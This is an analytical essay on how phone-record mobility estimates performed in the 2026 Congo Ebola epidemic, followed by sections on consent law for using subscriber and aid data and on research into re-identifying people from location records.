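Flowminder published its first analysis of the 2026 Ebola epidemic on 28 May, 13 days after Congo's government declared the outbreak. *Population movements from Bunia, Mongbwalu and Rwampara* (2026) covers every Vodacom subscriber recorded at least once in those three health zones of Ituri province between 3 and 23 April, the three weeks before the first known death. It reports the share of this group that had been recorded in each of the other health zones by 24 May. Lita had the highest share at 22%, followed by Nizi with 16% and Bambu with 12%. Goma, the largest city in the east, ranked 45th with 0.14%.

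Lita had no confirmed or suspected cases at the time. Flowminder pointed out that the travellers might have come from unaffected parts of the three zones, but advised responders to check how well surveillance in Lita worked. Lita did turn out to have Ebola.

Reuters and others reported that all ten of the top destinations had confirmed cases by the end of June. In Flowminder's second analysis, of 29 June, 21 of the top 30 destinations had cases, compared with only 6 of the next 30. These figures show how well travel matched the distribution of cases, not whether it predicted that distribution. *Regional overview* (2026), by the humanitarian mapping initiative REACH, gives the date of the first confirmed case in each of the 55 zones affected by 18 August. By its dates, eight of the top ten zones in Flowminder's May analysis already had a case on the day the analysis was published. The other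 two, Tchomia and Drodro, had their first confirmed cases on 9 June and 17 June.

A fairer test leaves out the zones that had a case by 27 May and asks which of the others went on to report one. Combining the May ranking with REACH's dates gives this result:

| Position in the ranking of 28 May | Zones with no case by 27 May | First case between 28 May and 18 August | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 17 | 14 | 82% |
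| 31–60 | 28 | 15 | 54% |
| All other zones | 455 | 7 | 2% |

The ranking did well on this test. Four of the 14 first cases in the top row date from 28 May, which leaves ten that Flowminder could have warned about. For those ten, the warning came 4 to 48 days before the first case, with a median of about 20 days. Three zones in the top 30, Watsa, Nyarambe and Biringi, had no confirmed case by 18 August.

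REACH's dates are probably not when officials learned of each case. By those dates, 16 zones outside the original three had cases by 27 May, whereas Flowminder knew of only ten. Bambu, for instance, has a first case dated 20 May in REACH's table but only suspected cases in Flowminder's report. So in some of the supposedly early zones, the virus had arrived but officials had not yet confirmed it, and a list of likely destinations was still useful there.

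Confirmed cases are also a biased measure of the ranking's accuracy. In August, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) estimated that the authorities were detecting only 30–40% of infections, according to Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak may be 3 times larger than official count* (2026). If health teams followed Flowminder's advice and searched harder in the highly ranked zones, they would have found more cases there, making the ranking appear more accurate than it was. The size of this effect is unknown.

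The ranking failed in two ways. Goma ranked 45th and Miti-Murhesa 126th, yet both had cases in May, as Flowminder pointed out. The June analysis also had no usable records for some zones, two of which, Mangala and Vuhovi, had confirmed cases by 10 June.

### How well a simple guess would have done

The top 14 destinations in the May ranking were all in Ituri. A map was enough to predict that the virus would spread to neighbouring zones, so the phone records were useful only for what they added to that prediction.

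The simplest rule would have been to watch the whole of Ituri province. Of its 36 health zones, 24 had no case by 27 May, and 16 of those (67%) reported one by 18 August. Flowminder's top 30 included 17 zones with no case by 27 May, and 14 of those (82%) later reported one, so it did better while giving teams fewer places to watch. The ranking also helped distinguish between zones within Ituri. Of the 14 unaffected Ituri zones in the top 30, 12 later had a case, compared with 4 of the 10 that ranked lower or had no data. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the phone records gave information that the provincial boundary did not.

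Road maps are a harder baseline for phone data to beat. REACH observed that the virus had mainly spread to new zones along major roads. When a case appeared in Buta, in Bas-Uele province, REACH warned on 18 August of routes leading from there to the provinces of Mongala and Sud-Ubangi. By 30 October, Sud-Ubangi was on the list of affected provinces (Kaleme 2026, *Provincial Index Case of Bundibugyo Ebolavirus Disease in South Kivu Province*). Mongala was still not on it in early December. REACH's maps combined roads with Flowminder's estimates, so the warning did not rest on roads alone. But Flowminder had no usable data for three zones of Sud-Ubangi, and the road map had no such gaps.

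Buta is also an example of a correct prediction with the wrong explanation. In its 17 July analysis, Flowminder ranked Buta 12th among the zones most connected to the city of Kisangani and suggested giving it priority. Buta had its first case on 14 August, but REACH reports that the infection came from Haut-Uele province, not Kisangani.

*Planetary Prediction Engine* (Ma, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google Research and Congo's National Institute of Biomedical Research (INRB), is the nearest thing to a formal comparison. It describes an AI system that uses large language models to choose data and build a forecasting model. Each week the system listed the ten unaffected zones with the highest predicted risk. Over five weeks between May and July, 18 zones reported their first case, and 15 of them (83%) were on that week's list. The INRB's published model, the study's baseline,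 identified about 73%, or roughly 13 of the 18. A version of the system with added geographic data but without its most complex inputs identified 14.

The difference between the best and the worst of these models is about two zones. The 95% confidence interval for the best runs from 61% to 94%, so chance could explain the difference. The scores also don't isolate what phone records contributed, because estimates of people's movements are only one of the models' inputs. Several methods reached a similar level, as the gravity model nearly did in Haiti. Five lists of ten make 50 warnings, of which 15 came true within the week, so acting on every warning would have meant responding to 35 that did not.

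Another candidate for the best available alternative is the priority ranking of health zones in *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease* (Akem and Oben, 2026). It used public situation reports and official statements up to 27 May, almost the same cut-off as Flowminder's first list. Someone could score both rankings against the same later cases in an afternoon, and could add a list of zones ordered by road travel time from Bunia. No one appears to have published this comparison, although it would answer the most important question about accuracy.

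The Congo analyses weaken a strong argument that advocates made against simple models in 2014, that travel changes during an epidemic and only current records show the change. Flowminder wrote in July that its data ended on 8 June because it lacked the resources to check later records, and that this mattered little because travel patterns are generally stable from month to month. REACH was still using April journeys in August. The study in *Science* that Gavi described predicted later infections from movements in March. If old records are good enough, most of the benefit could come from a table of normal travel that analysts prepare before any emergency. Flowminder already produces monthly figures of this kind for Congo. Current records would still matter where fighting or a closed road suddenly moves people, as often happens in eastern Congo.

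### Kisangani: the one decision on record

The best evidence of influence concerns Kisangani, a river port that connects eastern and western Congo but does not border the areas first affected. In May, Flowminder ranked the city's central zone, Makiso-Kisangani, 31st, with 0.35% of the group. A month later it was 22nd, and Flowminder named it as a place without confirmed cases that needed attention. The first cases there date from 10 July.

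Olivier Le Polain, who heads epidemiology and analytics for emergency response at WHO, told Reuters that by mid-June the data showed a significant risk to Kisangani and that the virus could get there faster than WHO had thought. He added, "We strengthened operations there before the first cases were detected." If he is right, the estimates reached a decision-maker more than three weeks early and changed what WHO did. This is the strongest claim of benefit in any published account of the 2026 response.

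This evidence is a single statement, made two months afterwards by an official whose organisation chose to use the data. It includes no figures for staff, tests or beds. Le Polain also said that the risk to Kisangani "was not a huge surprise", so WHO would presumably have prepared the city eventually without the data. In that case, the benefit of the data was earlier preparation, perhaps by a few weeks. That could still be a large benefit, since one undetected patient in a crowded ward can infect a dozen people.

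Flowminder's June analysis also singled out four zones that had no confirmed cases but had strong links to the affected towns of Nord-Kivu province. Mandima had its first case on 29 June, the day the analysis was published, Makiso-Kisangani on 10 July and Lubero on 2 August. Mutwanga had none by 18 August. The three zones that Flowminder ranked in July as most connected to the affected parts of Kisangani all had a case within four weeks. Two of them, Kabondo and Tshopo, are districts of the same city, so they could have been identified without phone records.

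It is unclear whether the people of Kisangani fared better as a result. By 18 August seven zones in the surrounding province, Tshopo, had confirmed cases, but the province did not become a third centre of the epidemic. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) attributes over 90% of the new cases in the three weeks before 2 December to Ituri and Nord-Kivu. Early preparation could explain this pattern, but it could also be that fewer infected people arrived, or that Kisangani's hospitals were easier to reach and safer to work in than those in a war zone.

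Comparing Kisangani with Isiro, the capital of Haut-Uele, could help to separate these explanations. Isiro ranked just two places below Kisangani in May and recorded its first case on 13 July, three days after Kisangani. If WHO reinforced Isiro less, investigators could compare how long the first patients in each city waited for isolation and how many people each patient infected. The answer would be rough, because the cities differ in size and much else, but this kind of evidence is missing so far.

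### Kinshasa and WHO's 70% forecast

Flowminder's July analysis found that 15 of the 50 zones most connected to Kisangani were in Kinshasa province, home to the capital. In late June, WHO had already presented a model that, Reuters reported, gave a 70% probability of a case "being detected there by the end of September". Reuters's previous sentence mentions both Kinshasa and neighbouring countries, but "there" most likely means Kinshasa. Uganda had already confirmed imported cases by then, so forecasting a case in a neighbouring country would have been pointless.

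On that reading, the event did not occur. WHO counted seven affected provinces in late September. Kinshasa is not among the seven that Kaleme lists a month later, or among the eight in Herriman (2026), *Ebola outbreak update as of December 1*. Kenya did report its first case in early October, in a Kenyan citizen who had been living in Congo (Xinhua, *Kenya confirms first Ebola case after patient dies*, 2026).

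One miss is weak evidence against the forecast, because events with a 70% probability should fail to happen three times in ten. In June the EU's disease control agency, ECDC, appraised the available models and called their estimates highly uncertain. The miss still matters to anyone who had to spend money because of the forecast. Preparing Kinshasa, a city of well over ten million people, is expensive, and any teams and tests sent there were unavailable in Nord-Kivu, where cases rose by 73% in the first three weeks of September, according to Xinhua's *WHO warns DR Congo Ebola outbreak still uncontrolled as cases surge* (2026). It is not public whether WHO moved resources to Kinshasa on the scale needed to prepare the city. Preparation there may also have kept the virus out, or a case may have gone unnoticed.

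A forecast that officials act on can look wrong because they prevented the outbreak it predicted. All ten top destinations in Congo reported cases, so the forecasts look accurate, but this also means nobody kept the virus out of those places. At most, the estimates could have led to earlier detection and smaller outbreaks there.

### What travel estimates could not supply

The epidemic kept growing throughout the period in which Flowminder published its analyses.

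| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases | Confirmed deaths | Health zones affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 14 July | 2,073 | 796 | 45 |
| 18 August | 4,945 | 2,325 | 55 |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 | 69 |

The first two rows come from Mwenebitu, Areda and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections*, the third from REACH and the last from WHO. By mid-July the proportional growth rate was falling, but Mwenebitu and colleagues warn that national totals cannot show whether the response, better reporting or something else caused this. The highest of their three scenarios projected 10,839 cases by mid-January 2027, and the real count passed that number more than six weeks before then.

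These totals suggest that the response had bigger problems than not knowing where the virus would go next. Ebola's spread depends on whether health workers find infected people quickly, isolate them and bury the dead safely, and the response did all three poorly. The totals don't show that phone data failed, since the epidemic might have been worse without it and a ranking of destinations can't contain an epidemic by itself.

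- **Contacts.** In June, teams were tracing 57% of known contacts, up from about 45% a few weeks earlier, according to Schroeder, Bateman and colleagues (2026), a group of crisis-data specialists. By the autumn the rate was between 79% and 84%, still below WHO's target of 95%. Even a high rate applies only to contacts that teams know about. In August, Africa CDC reported that fewer than 10% of newly detected patients had been on a contact list.
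- **Burials.** Around 60–70% of deaths were occurring outside treatment centres in August, according to Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak may have begun in February* (2026). On 1 December the figure was 25 out of 40. A family often buries such a person without protection. In June, data on safe burials was largely absent.
- **Supplies.** Schroeder and colleagues could find no public list of treatment units in June and little information on where protective equipment was going. They saw no clear link between the forecasts and the people who planned deliveries. About half of the affected zones had no coordination structure, laboratory testing or logistics coordination.

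Schroeder and colleagues note that modellers had built Flowminder's estimates into several risk models, so the figures did circulate. That does not mean they reached the person who decides which truck goes to Drodro.

The estimates also started late. WHO said in August that genetic sequencing pointed to transmission from as early as February. Flowminder first followed people present in April, which was the best choice given what was known in May. Travellers may have carried the virus out of Ituri for two months before that. An analysis that begins only when an outbreak is declared cannot help with those journeys.

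The records themselves leave two other gaps. They cover only one operator, Vodacom, which leads the market in Ituri, where the ranking did best. Flowminder and UN officials are seeking agreements with its competitors. A Congolese operator's records also give at best a partial picture of movement beyond the border. Officials on the Ugandan side count and question travellers, and their data proved more informative than phone records could have been. Oxford Martin School's *Estimating the size of an Ebola outbreak* (2026) reports that 90.6% of trips to Uganda from Ituri and Nord-Kivu lasted a week or less and 64.7% lasted less than a day.

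Kim, Mills and Donnelly (2026), in *Cross-border travel patterns affect magnitude estimates for the Ebola Bundibugyo epidemic*, used such data to estimate how many infections Congo had early in the epidemic. They also learned that all the imported patients Uganda had confirmed by then had crossed the border to seek medical care. At this border, then, some of the sick travelled differently from the healthy, which partly answers a question left open in West Africa. A count of all travellers will therefore underestimate how many infected people go to places with a good hospital and overestimate how many go to places with a busy market. Flowminder's estimates rest on the same kind of count, and nobody has measured how far this distorts its rankings inside Congo.

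## Consent in an emergency

Even if an arrangement benefits the public, the people concerned can still reasonably object that nobody asked them. Subscribers had no say in Congo's 2020 arrangement, for example.

Consent is valid when it is informed, specific, free and revocable. A person must know what will happen to the data and what could go wrong, agree to one particular use, be able to refuse without penalty, and be able to withdraw later. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines consent in its rules as a freely given, specific and informed indication of the person's wishes. The 2010 data protection act of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) also requires consent to be unequivocal and express, so silence does not count. A woman who gives a clinic her number so that it can ring her with a test result has consented to that call, but not to the clinic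 passing her number to researchers.

Organisations often use the word "consent" for other arrangements, which differ in who decides and in what happens to the data of a person who does nothing.

| Arrangement | Who decides | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | the person | nobody uses the data |
| Opt-out | the person, if they hear of it | the organisation uses the data |
| Notice | the organisation, which announces what it is doing | the organisation uses the data |
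| Regulator's permission | a public body | the organisation uses the data |
| Community agreement | chiefs, elders or a committee | the organisation uses the data |

A regulator can make a release of phone data lawful and a chief can make it acceptable, but neither can consent for a subscriber. The ECOWAS act allows only a legal or judicial representative, or one the person has agreed to, to consent for someone else, which rules out most chiefs and camp committees. Their agreement is still worth having because a committee may see that a map of journeys would expose a whole ethnic group, a danger that no single subscriber can judge or accept on the group's behalf.

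### Phone records and registration desks

When customers buy a SIM card, they formally accept that the operator will keep records for billing, usually without reading the contract. They have not agreed to let anyone use those records to map their journeys. Every operator keeps such records, so customers can avoid them only by giving up their phones.

Asking customers for consent again in an emergency is difficult but not impossible. An operator could text all its customers and use only the records of those who reply yes. If 4% did, the sample would include, of the invented weekly travellers from Kailahun (400 to Kenema, 150 to Bo and 90 to Freetown), only about 16, 6 and 4, and chance could easily put Freetown ahead of Bo. The people who reply would also be those who can read the message and trust the sender, and they may travel differently from the rest.

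If 4% of customers text back to refuse under an opt-out, the estimate hardly changes, but nobody can tell whether the other 96% agreed, never saw the message or had lent their phone to someone else that week. Where a village shares one phone, the customer who answers may not be the person whose journey is in the record.

A hungry person at an aid registration desk can't freely refuse a clerk who controls the food, even if the clerk explains everything and waits for an answer. A mother who hears that registration requires a fingerprint will give one, and the agency learns nothing from her agreement. In its handbook on data protection in humanitarian action, the ICRC therefore advises agencies not to rely on consent if refusing would mean going without aid. It also advises against taking a fingerprint just to confirm consent, because that can itself amount to collecting biometric data.

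The agency may still ask questions. It needs to know a household's size to hand out the right ration, and it can collect that information on its own responsibility, as long as it says so and doesn't ask for a signature that implies a choice. Consent can be valid for extras, such as passing the data to a university, if people can refuse without losing anything.

### Liberian law and Liberia's refusal

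McDonald makes the main legal case against releasing the Ebola records, using Liberia as the example. Liberia's constitution protects privacy, and a regional act and a national act protect personal data. Phone companies could therefore release records lawfully only with subscribers' consent or under emergency powers. By McDonald's account, Liberia refused to release them.

The three laws support this argument to different degrees. Liberia's 1986 constitution forbids interference with a person's privacy, family, home or correspondence except by order of a court. A lawyer could dispute whether a list of phone towers is correspondence, but the exception for court orders suggests that a ministry's request is not enough.

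The ECOWAS act is more permissive than McDonald's conclusion. The leaders of Liberia and Sierra Leone signed it in February 2010, but Guinea's did not. Article 23 lets an organisation process data without consent when this is necessary to meet a legal obligation, perform a contract with the person, protect that person's own interests or rights, or carry out a public interest mission. The mission can belong to the organisation that holds the data or the one that receives it, so a health ministry fighting Ebola would qualify easily. But article 12 requires permission from the national data protection authority, and Liberia had no such authority in 2014. Article 36 allows transfers outside the region only to countries that protect privacy adequately, which is another obstacle for researchers in Boston or Stockholm.

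The Telecommunications Act of 2007 gives McDonald much stronger support. A company may not disclose anything beyond a customer's name, address and listed number without the customer's written consent, unless a law requires or permits it. The company may keep billing information only for billing and may not use customer information for purposes it did not state at the start. Read literally, the act protects the calls and locations that researchers want, but not the names they usually offer to work without. The billing rule might even prevent an operator from counting its customers' journeys itself.

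The act also lets a circuit court judge order a company to provide traffic information without customers' consent, so emergency powers were not the only alternative to consent. In a public disaster or state of emergency, companies must follow directions on telecommunications services from the ministry responsible for disaster co-ordination. Liberia was under a state of emergency from August to November 2014, so the ministry could have tried issuing such a direction. It is unclear whether a direction about services can cover customers' records, because the act's section on national security explicitly mentions access to information and its section on disasters does not.

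Liberia's refusal is weak evidence that McDonald has read the law correctly. Researchers got no records from Sierra Leone or Guinea in the worst months either, and The Economist blamed a lack of political will among the region's regulators and operators. In 2015, under the same act, Liberian operators supplied the individual records, without names, that Shibasaki used. Economists later used more than 233 million Liberian records to study whether phone coverage affected the reporting of Ebola cases. A judge or a ministry may have authorised these releases, or the companies may have assumed that removing the names was enough, although Flowminder's *Data protection and privacy regulatory environment* classes individual movement records as personal data even without names.

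The act is still in force. In May 2026, Liberia's telecoms regulator found that Orange Liberia had broken the regulator's rules on customer confidentiality, allAfrica reported.

### The public interest as a substitute

The usual reply to McDonald is that consent cannot be a requirement because nobody can ask millions of subscribers in time, and that the public interest in stopping an epidemic is justification enough.

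Nobody can obtain individual consent in time, but an operator can text a notice to its customers within a day and accept refusals. Before any emergency, it could announce in its contracts and on the radio that it may count journeys during epidemics. *Basic principles of data protection*, a chapter of the ICRC's handbook, allows public notices or later individual notice when an agency cannot inform each person at once.

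Consent does not become unnecessary when it cannot be obtained. Doctors treat an unconscious patient without asking because the treatment is in the patient's own interest and nearly everyone would agree to it. A phone subscriber in Monrovia gains little from a map that sends a health team to a distant district, so the comparison with medical treatment works only if one person's interest can justify using another person's data. The ICRC accepts that it can, since its legal basis of "vital interest" includes protecting the life or health of others. For ordinary personal data, the nearest exception in the ECOWAS act covers only the person the data describes, so a release in West Africa would have to be justified by the public interest.

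In the legal sense, a public interest must be a task assigned to a particular body. Disease control is a health ministry's task by law, and international law gives UN agencies such as UNHCR their mandates. A university has no such mandate for epidemics, so it would have to work for a body that has one.

The use must also be necessary, which the ICRC takes to mean more than convenient. CartONG's guide for NGOs, *Legal bases for Data processing*, says an organisation has no legal basis for using data if it could reasonably achieve the same purpose without them. Phone records do not easily pass this test, because a gravity model predicted the spread of cholera in Haiti almost as well. The test also applies to the form of the data. If tables of totals from the operator would be enough, researchers do not need the individual records, even if the ministry needs the estimates.

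A sound public interest basis removes only the need for consent. Under the ECOWAS act, organisations must still tell people who will receive the data and why, hear objections made for legitimate reasons, and avoid uses incompatible with the purpose of collection. The ICRC also expects an agency to assess the risks first and to consider not using the data if those risks are particularly high.

A narrower version of the argument still holds. When there is no time to ask everyone, a body with a legal mandate may approve an analysis it needs, if it announces the analysis and lets people object. The ministry requested the Congolese arrangement of 2020 and the regulator endorsed it, but it is less clear how subscribers would have heard about it or objected.

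The phone industry's guidelines of October 2014 set out the privacy standards that operators would apply "in these exceptional circumstances" (GSMA, 2014). The guidelines could limit what an operator did with phone records, but they could not make releasing the records lawful in Liberia if national law forbade it. In its Covid-19 guidelines, the GSMA (2020) advised operators to go to the courts when the legal basis was unclear, an option the Liberian act would have allowed in 2014.

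### What users and officials in East Africa said

Little is known about what subscribers think. *Ethical, Legal, and Sociocultural Issues in the Use of Mobile Technologies* (Sekandi, Murray and colleagues, 2022) reviews 33 studies of phones and health from Uganda, Kenya and Tanzania. Only two analysed aggregated call records, and neither explored subscribers' views. Most of the others concern text messages, apps and phone surveys, where researchers can ask each participant for consent.

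Even when people consent, they often poorly understand what they are agreeing to. In one Kenyan study, more than half the participants did not understand several terms in the explanation, such as "wireless" and "email", in either English or the local language. In Uganda, people who answered a survey on a computer feared that it was also recording their voices. Call records would be harder to explain than these technologies because subscribers never see them.

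Many participants feared the people they lived with. HIV patients worried that a relative would read a reminder on a shared phone, and some women thought that a survey call in a man's voice would make their husbands suspect an affair. Some of the 14 officials and other specialists interviewed in Uganda were concerned that someone could trace a respondent, because every phone number there must now be linked to a national identity number.

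At a workshop, 27 specialists in mobile health concluded that informed consent must remain a precondition for such tools. But in their tuberculosis research in Uganda, Sekandi and colleagues had difficulty obtaining call records from phone companies even with the phone owners' signed consent, because nobody had yet turned the country's 2019 data protection law into clear rules for health research.

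Opinions on consent may also depend on what the data is used for. *Botswana tuberculosis (TB) stakeholders broadly support scaling up next-generation whole genome sequencing* quotes a TB survivor who did not mind not being asked for consent, as long as nobody published names. A physician in the same study thought that routine disease surveillance needed no consent but that reusing a patient's sample for research did. Two interviews about TB samples are weak evidence about phone records, but the physician's distinction is useful. By that distinction, estimating travel for a ministry during an outbreak is surveillance, while using the same records for a journal article two years later is research.

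Learning more would not cost much. For *Public Views on Using Mobile Phone Call Detail Records in Health Research*, Jones, Daniels and colleagues (2019) held three workshops with 61 people, who completed a questionnaire before and after discussing the subject. A health ministry could do the same in Kinshasa or Monrovia before the next epidemic.

### Chatbots, interviews and lists of names

The ICRC's handbook lists complex new technology among the reasons not to rely on consent. Few people can judge the risk when their data passes through several companies in several countries, so the aid agency should take responsibility for that judgement. Most uses of frontier AI are complex in this way.

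Suppose a displaced man asks an agency's chatbot, on a messaging app, where he can get insulin. He could consent to the use of his own data if he knows that a machine is answering and who else receives his words. The platform is one recipient, since people who contact an agency through social media share a wide range of data with the platform, according to the ICRC's *What is the handbook on data protection in humanitarian action?* The company that runs the model may be another. His consent to get an answer would not cover using the conversation to train a model. The agency might prefer to rely on his vital interest instead of asking for consent, but CartONG advises that this basis cannot be used for health data if the person is able to consent. He cannot consent for his sister if he mentions that she is diabetic too.

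An interview gives the agency a better chance to ask for consent. Before it starts, a woman who has fled her village can tell the aid worker whether a model may summarise the transcript. Agreeing to be interviewed does not mean she has agreed to that. If she was interviewed last year without being asked, the agency has to go back to her or have another legal basis.

In *How are humanitarian organisations using AI for research*, Edwards, Cryan and Ali-Asghar-Lokhandwala found that several organisations they interviewed avoided the problem by keeping sensitive data about aid recipients out of external AI systems. They also report that ACCORD, the Austrian Red Cross department that compiles information on countries of origin for asylum cases, found invented details in AI summaries of documents. If a summary of the woman's interview contained invented details, her consent to the summary would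 not excuse the error.

When a volunteer pastes a list of 300 neighbours into a personal chatbot account to plan a food delivery, the neighbours aren't there to consent. They gave their names to get food, and the volunteer accepted the AI company's terms only for himself. The ECOWAS act exempts what individuals do purely for personal or domestic purposes, but a relief list hardly qualifies, and a volunteer network usually has no legal mandate to rely on instead of consent.

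The easiest solution is to leave the names out. The model needs household sizes and delivery points, and the volunteer can keep the names on paper next to the row numbers. Uploading the names would fail CartONG's test because the model can do the task without them. Some Sudanese volunteers have set their own rules about what to upload.

### Refusing without losing aid

The man who needs insulin can freely refuse the chatbot only if he can get the same information from a person, at a desk or on a phone line, without a much longer wait. He is not free to refuse if the chatbot answers in ten seconds and the helpline takes four days. An agency that closes its helpline to pay for the chatbot can no longer claim that its users consent. It would need another legal basis and would have to take responsibility for the risks itself.

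Refusals should stay out of the aid file so that the staff who allocate aid cannot see who refused. It is also easier for the woman to say no if the interviewer offers to take notes by hand before mentioning the model, because she does not have to ask for a favour.

An agency can check whether people had a real choice. Suppose that 1,000 people register and 100 of them decline to have a model process their details. If those 100 wait an average of nine days for a ration card and the others wait two, declining put them at a disadvantage, even if the consent form stated otherwise. If nobody declines, people most likely did not know they could.

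## Re-identification of people in phone data

Operators and researchers often answer the objection about consent by pointing out that the records contain no names. The strength of that answer depends on how hard it is to re-identify people, which means linking a record without names back to the person it describes. Since 2013, researchers have tested this on phone records, tables of totals and, most recently, written text. They have mostly found re-identification easier than the people who released the data believed.

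### Names, codes and totals

If an operator deletes names and phone numbers without replacing them, it leaves a list of unconnected events, such as a call through tower 7 at 07:12 and a text through tower 52 at 12:05. Nobody can follow a phone through such a list, so analysts can't use it to count journeys. They therefore nearly always ask for records with codes in place of names and numbers, which are more useful but also riskier.

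| What the operator does | What this prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes names and numbers | looking someone up, or following a phone | recognising a rare event, such as the only call from a remote tower that night |
| Replaces them with codes | looking someone up without the key to the codes | following one phone for months and recognising its owner by where it goes |
| Releases only totals | reading any one person's records | working out facts about a person when the totals are small, detailed or numerous |

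The operator can undo its own codes, so codes give no protection against an authority that can compel it to do so.

Gadotti, Rocher and colleagues (2024) write in *Anonymization*, a review of the research, that people often mistake coded records for anonymous ones. Under the EU's data protection regulation, coded records are still personal data. Truly anonymous data usually falls outside the regulation, so its holder may keep it indefinitely, use it for anything and pass it to anyone. In a well-known 1997 case, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts in an insurance dataset without names, using only his date of birth, sex and postal code from a public voter register.

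### Four places and times

Phone records contain no dates of birth, but they do contain movements. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues measured how distinctive movements are, using 15 months of coded records on 1.5 million people. Each record gave the hour and the antenna. The test worked like this:

1. Take one person's trace, the list of all the places and times at which the network recorded the phone.
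2. Pick four entries from it at random. These stand for what an outsider might happen to know about the person.
3. Count how many of the 1.5 million traces contain all four entries.
4. If only one does, the person is unique.
5. Repeat this for many people and work out the share who are unique.

Four places and times were enough to single out 95% of the people in the data. To see why the share is so high, suppose (with invented numbers) that 2,000 phones used the tower at a market one Tuesday morning. Of these, 60 were near the bus station on Thursday evening, three of the 60 were near a certain clinic the next Monday, and one of the three spent the following Sunday in a particular village. Thousands of people visit each place, but only one was at all four at those times.

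Making phone data coarser, by merging neighbouring antennas into larger areas and hours into longer periods, reduces its usefulness to a health ministry faster than it reduces the risk of re-identification. De Montjoye and colleagues coarsened data in this way and fitted a formula to the results. *openPDS*, a paper on protecting such data, describes the formula as giving the share of people who are unique in the data, based on its resolution and how much an outsider knows. The formula is a power law with a small exponent, so each doubling of the areas or the periods reduces that share by about the same small fraction. An outsider can offset the reduction by learning a few more places and times where a person has been.

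To identify the person behind a unique trace, an outsider needs the coded file and four known times and places for someone whose name they know. In a crisis, a soldier's checkpoint log or an aid agency's distribution list contains those details about named people. The random choice of points may exaggerate the danger, since people who queued at the same ration site on the same mornings would be hard to tell apart. But anyone who found the right trace could read the rest of it, including where the person slept and which clinics they visited.

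People have also been re-identified outside the laboratory. Gadotti and colleagues list taxi rides, bicycle hire and location data from phone apps among the datasets in which this has happened, and a member of the clergy reportedly resigned after someone identified him in data from the dating app Grindr. The evidence for phone records is less dramatic. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* reports that Sharad and Danezis found inadequate anonymisation in the data from the D4D challenge, in which the operator Orange gave African phone data to researchers. The operators in the ITU's 2015 Ebola project also supplied individual records with codes, two years after the 95% result appeared.

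### Does a larger crowd help?

Some researchers objected that 1.5 million people is a small population, and argued that in a file covering a whole country, most people would match at least one other person. El Emam and colleagues calculated that about 1% of people would be unique in a file of some 20 million, even to an outsider who knew four points about them.

*The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) tested this claim on three months of records for a million people. De Montjoye worked on both studies, so this is not an independent replication. With three known points, 98% of people were unique in a sample of 100,000, and 93% were unique in the full million. With four points, 98% were unique in the full million.

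They also found the flaw in the 1% estimate. El Emam's method assumes that everyone is either unique or has exactly one double. With two known points, 86% of the people in a sample of 200,000 were unique and 14% were not. The sample was a fifth of the full file, so a person's only double would have a one-in-five chance of being in it. The method would therefore put the share of people with a double in the full file at 70%, leaving 30% unique. In fact, 69% were unique. Presumably many of the others hardly left their neighbourhood and had dozens of doubles, so even a small sample included at least one.

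For larger populations they had to extrapolate. Their statistical model uses the daily rhythm of phone use, how often people return to their main places and how active they are. It predicts that four known points would single out 93% of people in a file of 60 million. When they varied the model's inputs, the estimate for 20 million people fell as low as 43%. They also proved a minimum that does not depend on the model. As a file grows, the share of people who are unique falls ever more slowly, so a straight line that continues the last measured slope must lie below the true curve. At 60 million people, that line gives a minimum of 22% with four known points and 87% with five.

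Farzanehfar and colleagues compare the 22% with the 5% re-identification risk that the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, accepts. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 22% applies to someone about whom an outsider already knows four points, and most people in a file are of no interest to anyone. But the 22% is more relevant for a local journalist or an opposition organiser.

Sparse phone use gives some protection against re-identification. In Shenzhen, China, *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75% of people, and that adding more points raised the share to a maximum of nearly 80%. Only 37% of Shenzhen's mobile users were frequent callers, compared with 80% in the United States. Many subscribers in rural Congo probably leave still fewer records, which makes them harder to single out. Traders, officials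 and aid workers, who are on the phone all day, do not get this protection.

### What totals can give away

Gadotti and colleagues conclude that releasing totals instead of individual traces makes attacks much harder in practice. An outsider could still identify someone by comparing totals.

Suppose an operator publishes a table showing that 120 subscribers travelled from a mining town to a port on 4 May. A week later one customer objects to the use of his records, and the operator republishes the table without him, so the count falls to 119. Anyone who knows who objected can now tell that he made the journey. A rule that hides counts below 15 would not have helped him, because neither count is small. Researchers call this differencing. The operator can avoid it by leaving the old table alone and omitting the customer only from new ones. Differencing is a bigger problem for websites that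 calculate totals on request, because users can request totals for two groups that differ by one person. Gadotti and colleagues report that nine of 35 such public health sites run by American states were vulnerable.

Totals can also reveal whether a particular person is among those counted, which researchers call membership inference. *Knock Knock, Who's There?* (Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro, 2017) was the first paper to show this for location data. Its method needed individual records for many other people in the same area, and companies dismissed the risk because few outsiders have such records. *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data* (Guan, Cretu and colleagues, 2024) showed that an outsider can do it without those records, knowing only some of the target's movements.

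They scored their method on the scale used for the Haiti cholera predictions, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.99 on exact totals for groups of 1,000 people, both with phone records and with Twitter posts from Milan. The score stayed above 0.9 under common protections, including noise that hides single visits. With that noise, it was still 0.84 on the phone records when an outsider knew only a tenth of the target's movements.

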